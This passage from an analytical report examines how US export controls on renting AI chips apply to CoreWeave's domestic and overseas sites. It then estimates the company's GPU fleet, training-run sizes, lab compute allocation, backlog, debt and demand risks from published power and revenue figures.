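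The rule does not appear to stop a Chinese customer from renting chips in Texas either, because it covers exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, and renting out a chip that stays in Texas is none of these. Wiley notes that the rule narrows the government's old position on cloud access without entirely reversing it. Other restrictions could apply, for example if the customer were working for a foreign military. Even so, a Chinese company might need permission to rent 1,000 H100s in Indonesia but not in Texas. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap. There is no evidence that CoreWeave has rented chips to restricted customers in either place.

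### A CoreWeave site abroad, rented to a reseller

CoreWeave has contracted more than 1.3 GW of power abroad, including at sites in India, Indonesia and Spain. The Indonesian site should begin operating around February 2028. Suppose CoreWeave rents part of the site to an Indonesian cloud company, which rents the chips to its own customers.

CoreWeave would first need to get the chips into Indonesia. As an American company, it could use the exemption from the country license if the exporter filed the monthly reports. It would not need the exemption in Spain or India, which are not among the five countries. The exemption would probably not cover an Omni deal with an Indonesian company, because a foreign company would own the chips.

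CoreWeave would then have to identify the Indonesian company's own customers, because the rule covers "direct or indirect access". About 760 H100s and their servers draw roughly 1 MW, less than 0.3% of the site's 360 MW, so the reseller could exceed the threshold by giving Chinese companies a tiny part of the site. Several small Chinese customers might together exceed it, since the rule adds up the computing power at each data center.

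If CoreWeave knew about these customers when it ordered the chips, the exporter would need a license before shipping the chips. If the reseller signed the customers up later, the site would need a license at that point, but the rule doesn't make entirely clear whether CoreWeave or the reseller should apply. CoreWeave could address this in the contract by requiring the reseller to identify its customers and their parent companies, forbidding it to supply Chinese companies without approval, and keeping the right to cut off access. These terms would work much better if CoreWeave ran the cluster than if it handed the reseller a block of servers, because when running the cluster CoreWeave could see when the reseller created new accounts.

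CoreWeave's share prospectus lists export controls among the risks to its business. That risk is likely to grow as CoreWeave builds abroad, partly because the rules may change again before the Indonesian site opens. CoreWeave also has to satisfy its suppliers. CNBC reported that some sellers of Nvidia chips have told neoclouds they will not supply them if any capacity goes to Chinese companies (described in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). This is stricter than the government's rule, which allows small rentals without a license and larger ones with one.

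### Benefits and costs of the rule

Supporters can point to how much some Chinese labs rely on rented chips. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas Nvidia chips. This is good evidence that the chips matter to Moonshot, but the estimate is for a complete loss of access. The rule allows small rentals and licenses, and Chinese labs can also buy domestic chips, so the actual delay will probably be shorter. A lab that wants the restrictions lifted might also exaggerate the harm.

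AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that companies have delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule. Some of this business may resume once BIS grants licenses, and other customers may rent the same chips. CoreWeave probably loses few sales directly, because its known customers are mostly American and European. Its main cost from the rule is likely to be checking resellers and their customers at foreign sites, which a smaller cloud would find harder to afford.

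Critics also argue that customers will move to clouds outside the United States. Heim and Egan raised this concern about American action in general, and added that American companies might transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners. The 2026 rule partly prevents this because it applies to chips wherever they are, so a Malaysian cloud with Nvidia hardware needs a license just as CoreWeave does. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Customers could still move to clouds that use Chinese chips, or to small operators willing to break the rules. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to respond by training their models at home and running them overseas. The rule makes no general exception for inference, so those labs would still need a licensed data center or one below the threshold.

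## Estimating training scale and future investment from CoreWeave's figures

A regulator could order CoreWeave to report how many chips it runs, but forecasters have to estimate the number from published figures, starting from either power or revenue. Both methods give a fair idea of the company's total capacity, but they are much less useful for estimating the compute used for any one model.

### From power to chips

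Before going public, CoreWeave reported that it was running more than 250,000 GPUs on more than 360 MW of active power at the end of 2024, or about 1.4 kW per GPU. Most of these GPUs were versions of Nvidia's H100, according to The Next Platform's *CoreWeave’s 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds*. An H100 draws up to 700 W, while chips from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation draw 1,200 to 1,400 W, according to Introl's *Physical Infrastructure for 1200W GPUs*.

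GPUs account for only part of a data center's power use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the other parts of a server add 53% to the power its GPUs use. Equipment outside the servers adds another 14% to that total, and cooling and electrical losses add 40% to the result. A 1,200 W chip therefore needs about 2.1 kW before cooling and electrical losses, and 2.9 kW including them.

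| Power per GPU | What it assumes | GPUs on 1.7 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 kW | CoreWeave's fleet at the end of 2024 | about 1.2 million |
| 2 kW | Blackwell chips, without cooling | about 850,000 |
| 2.9 kW | Blackwell chips, with cooling | about 580,000 |

It is unclear whether active power includes cooling. By Epoch AI's ratios, an H100 needs 1.2 kW without cooling and 1.7 kW with it, and CoreWeave's 1.4 kW falls in between. The fleet contains both old and new chips, so 850,000 to 1.2 million GPUs is a reasonable estimate for September 2026, though the true number could be lower.

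### From chips to a training run

The size of a training run follows from a simple formula:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that the training job achieves, is well below 100%. Suppose a lab trains a model on 100,000 Blackwell chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip has a peak speed of 2.5×10^15 operations per second and the lab achieves 40% utilization, the run uses about 8×10^26 operations.

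Two of these inputs, peak speed and utilization, are quite uncertain. The peak speed is for 16-bit calculations, and chips of this generation work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that most frontier training runs now use 8 bits, which would double the estimate to 1.6×10^27 operations. Lower utilization could reduce the estimate. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15% to 35% for the main stage of training on an older Nvidia chip, and less for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from trial and error. At 20% utilization, the 16-bit run would use 4×10^26 operations.

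### From money to power

CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $14.6 billion on an annualized basis, and its active power averaged about 1.6 GW, so customers were paying about $9 billion a year per active gigawatt. At 2 kW per chip, this is about $2.10 per chip-hour, within the $1.50 to $3.00 range Denain and Wu assumed for the rental market.

A forecaster can use this rate to convert a contract into capacity. Meta's first contract, worth up to $14.2 billion over six years, would pay for about 0.26 GW. If its later $21 billion contract also runs for six years, it would pay for about 0.38 GW, or 190,000 chips at 2 kW each. If it runs for five years instead, it would pay for 0.46 GW.

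The rate varies by quarter. The same calculation gives about $8.3 billion per gigawatt-year for the second quarter of 2026 and $10.3 billion for the third quarter of 2025. Much of this variation probably comes from the delay between switching on power and earning revenue from it. Prices are another source of error because CoreWeave's average includes old contracts at old prices, so a customer signing today may get less capacity for the same money. If Meta agreed to pay 25% more than the average, its $21 billion would buy 0.31 GW for six years instead of 0.38 GW.

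The mix of chips matters more when converting power into operations. By the figures above, a megawatt of Blackwell chips can perform about 1.8 times as many operations as a megawatt of H100s, so a forecaster who knows a customer's power but not its chips could be wrong by almost a factor of two.

The money method can be tested on OpenAI, which has published its total power capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that this capacity grew from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW during 2025, and cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year. If growth was steady, capacity averaged 1.25 GW. At CoreWeave's rate, $16 billion would buy 1.75 GW, 40% more than that average. OpenAI may have paid other providers more than CoreWeave charges, or the $16 billion may include other services.

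### Anthropic's training figures

Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 gave forecasters another way to check their estimates. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes data on how Anthropic's models have improved at predicting text. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Outside estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point and said that some models had used considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

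On the assumptions above, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 90 days on about 13,000 Blackwell chips. Those chips would draw about 26 MW, or 1.5% of CoreWeave's active power. Heim and colleagues earlier estimated that a run of the same size and length would take 60,000 H100s. Their number is much higher because Blackwell chips are about 2.5 times as fast as H100s and because their estimate implies a utilization of only about 22%.

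The cost is also small compared with Anthropic's budget. At $2.10 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $58 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about 170 times as much. Forecasters could therefore infer very little about the size of one run from even a precise figure for a lab's total spending.

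Treating a whole contract as one training cluster leads to much larger errors. If Meta used 190,000 Blackwell chips for a single 90-day training run, the run would use about 1.5×10^27 operations, 15 times the 10^26 that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below. Meta may train larger models than Anthropic, but the size of its contract is not evidence of that.

Vladimir Nesov, an outside forecaster, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3×10^26 8-bit operations, using the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov halved the hardware estimate to 25,000 H100s and now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit numbers. Because 16-bit calculations run at half the speed, the two changes together cut the estimated number of operations by about three-quarters.

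Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, and Nesov expects that the largest ones used more than 10^26 operations. Even a training run of 3×10^26 operations would need only about 77 MW for 90 days, which is less than 5% of CoreWeave's active power.

### How labs divide their compute

Labs use much of their compute for inference, or running finished models for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. The research and development half includes much besides training released models, since labs also test ideas in smaller runs, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release.

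Denain and Wu estimated how much spending on research compute went to the final training runs of released models. For OpenAI in 2024, it was about $500 million out of $5 billion, or 10%. They found 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they went public. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ greatly in size and their results are similar.

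If OpenAI spent half its compute budget on research and a tenth of that on final training runs, those runs took about 5% of the total. Of 1.9 GW, that would be an average of 95 MW, shared among all the models it released in a year. This estimate is rough because the two fractions come from different years.

CoreWeave's figures are also a poor guide to a lab's total compute, because the largest labs rent from several providers. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the combined speed of a company's chips. Its median estimates for December 2025 were 1.74 million for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic. About 500,000 of Anthropic's were at a single Amazon campus in Indiana. Anthropic added CoreWeave as a supplier only in April 2026, so CoreWeave's 2025 accounts don't reflect any of the compute Anthropic was using that year.

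Epoch AI also studies data centers individually. It counts the cooling units on and around a building in satellite images, estimates how much heat they can remove, and from that works out the power of the computers inside. It checks the result against building permits and company statements where it can. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%.

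This method could show whether a large CoreWeave campus is really operating, but it may miss much of the company's capacity. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can overlook sites below 100 MW, and CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists more than 850 MW across 43 data centers, an average of about 20 MW each. Even when Epoch AI has measured a site well, it often cannot tell which lab is using the chips. The labs could publish this information themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company regularly report three measurements, one of which is how it allocates compute.

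### Future revenue and construction

CoreWeave's figures are more useful for forecasting investment because its customers make spending commitments years in advance. The table breaks down the $98.8 billion of remaining performance obligations from March 2026 by the company's expected schedule.

| Period | Share | Revenue | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 to March 2028 | 36% | $35.6 billion | $17.8 billion |
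| April 2028 to March 2030 | 39% | $38.5 billion | $19.3 billion |
| April 2030 to March 2033 | 25% | $24.7 billion | $8.2 billion |

The drop after March 2030 comes from existing contracts ending and is not a forecast of falling demand. CoreWeave has also signed many contracts since March, including more than $25 billion in new commitments early in the third quarter, according to CoreWeave (2026).

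Earning this revenue on schedule requires a lot of construction. At $9 billion per gigawatt-year, the older contracts alone would need about 2.1 GW in the second period, more than CoreWeave was running in September 2026. It had secured another 2.9 GW that was not yet active. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $26 billion, and the land, buildings and utilities another $12 billion. CoreWeave rents many of its buildings, so its main cost is the equipment, about $75 billion for 2.9 GW. If contracted power includes cooling, the equipment would cost closer to $54 billion.

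CoreWeave expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and construction in 2026, compared with $13 billion to $13.3 billion of revenue, according to EconoTimes. At that rate, equipping the remaining 2.9 GW would take roughly one and a half to two years. CoreWeave's spending is about 4% of the nearly $1 trillion a year that Epoch AI expects the whole industry to be investing in 2026, so a forecaster would also need the hyperscalers' plans.

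In 2025, a delay at a single outside data-center supplier led CoreWeave to cut its forecast for that year's revenue to $5.05–5.15 billion and its planned capital spending to $12–14 billion. According to StatementDog's *CoreWeave Inc (CRWV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), the contracts kept their full value and the revenue moved into the first quarter of 2026. The backlog was therefore a good guide to how much customers would buy, despite being a poor guide to timing.

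Buildings and power seem to be a bigger obstacle than installing the chips. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI.

### Debt and prepayments

CoreWeave has to pay for most of its equipment before the equipment earns anything. It reported that in the first quarter of 2026 it spent $7.7 billion on property and equipment, while its operations brought in $3.0 billion. More than $1 billion of that came from collecting unpaid customer bills. New debt and the sale of shares to Nvidia covered most of the difference. Some hardware makers also let CoreWeave pay over time, and it moved $1.5 billion of their bills into its debt during the quarter.

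CoreWeave's debt was $24.9 billion at the end of March, including $7.5 billion due within a year, and has since grown to nearly $47 billion. Net interest cost $846 million in the third quarter, up from $536 million in the first. Interest fell from 26% of revenue to 23% because revenue grew faster, but that is still a heavy burden for a company making a loss. CoreWeave issued several bonds at interest rates of 9% to 9.75%, and yields on its bonds have topped 16%. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, and yields that high mean investors were demanding a high return for the risk of not being repaid.

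Customers provide a growing share of CoreWeave's funding. They paid $2.1 billion in advance during the third quarter, more than CoreWeave's cash flow from operations, and the company expected $9 billion of prepayments, according to Global Data Center Hub. Prepayments reduce the need for loans and show that customers are serious about their orders. But CoreWeave will receive less cash when it delivers the capacity, because it will already have collected part of the payment and spent some of it on construction.

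### Firm demand or dependent commitments

Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, presents the backlog as evidence of firm demand, and Fortune (2026) reported in August 2026 that he had described the company's capacity as sold out. Global Data Center Hub also considers demand secure and sees power as the bottleneck. CoreWeave sells capacity under take-or-pay contracts, which its *Prospectus* defines as commitments to pay for a minimum amount whether or not the customer uses it.

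The labs' spending supports this view. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year. By May 2026, rental prices per GPU-hour had also risen by about 30% since the start of the year, which would be unlikely if providers had many idle chips.

Bond investors have been more cautious, as the 16% yields show. A take-or-pay contract protects CoreWeave only if the customer can pay, and OpenAI and Anthropic need rapid revenue growth or new investment to pay for everything they have ordered. Epoch AI warns that there is "no guarantee" that rapid growth in AI capital spending will continue after 2026. If that growth slowed, a lab could ask to delay or renegotiate its contracts, and CoreWeave would still owe interest on the debt it took on to buy equipment.

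OpenAI's direct contracts total at most $22.4 billion, or 17% of the September backlog. CoreWeave's indirect exposure is probably larger, because Microsoft may rent some of its capacity to serve OpenAI. Microsoft and Meta could keep paying from their other businesses if AI revenue disappointed, so their existing contracts are safer than the labs', though either company could still decline to renew.

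Nvidia's involvement makes demand harder to judge. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes Nvidia as going from a supplier to a "demand insurer" by promising to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity. Nvidia has also bought CoreWeave shares, so some of the money CoreWeave uses to buy from Nvidia comes from Nvidia itself. The promise may make lenders more willing to provide the rest.

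But the promise is small compared with CoreWeave's plans. Its initial value of $6.3 billion, spread over about six and a half years, would pay for only about 0.1 GW at current rates. That could help CoreWeave through a gap between customers, but not replace Microsoft or Meta as customers. Nvidia's $2 billion share purchase is also only about 5% of CoreWeave's capital spending for 2026. Nvidia would become much more important if it funded a large part of CoreWeave's spending in 2027, as Intrator has suggested it might.

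CoreWeave's near-term revenue is therefore fairly secure, provided the buildings are ready, but its revenue in later years depends more on whether the labs can keep growing. A default by CoreWeave would mainly affect future construction. Its existing chips would still work, and the lenders with claims on them would have a strong reason to keep renting them out.
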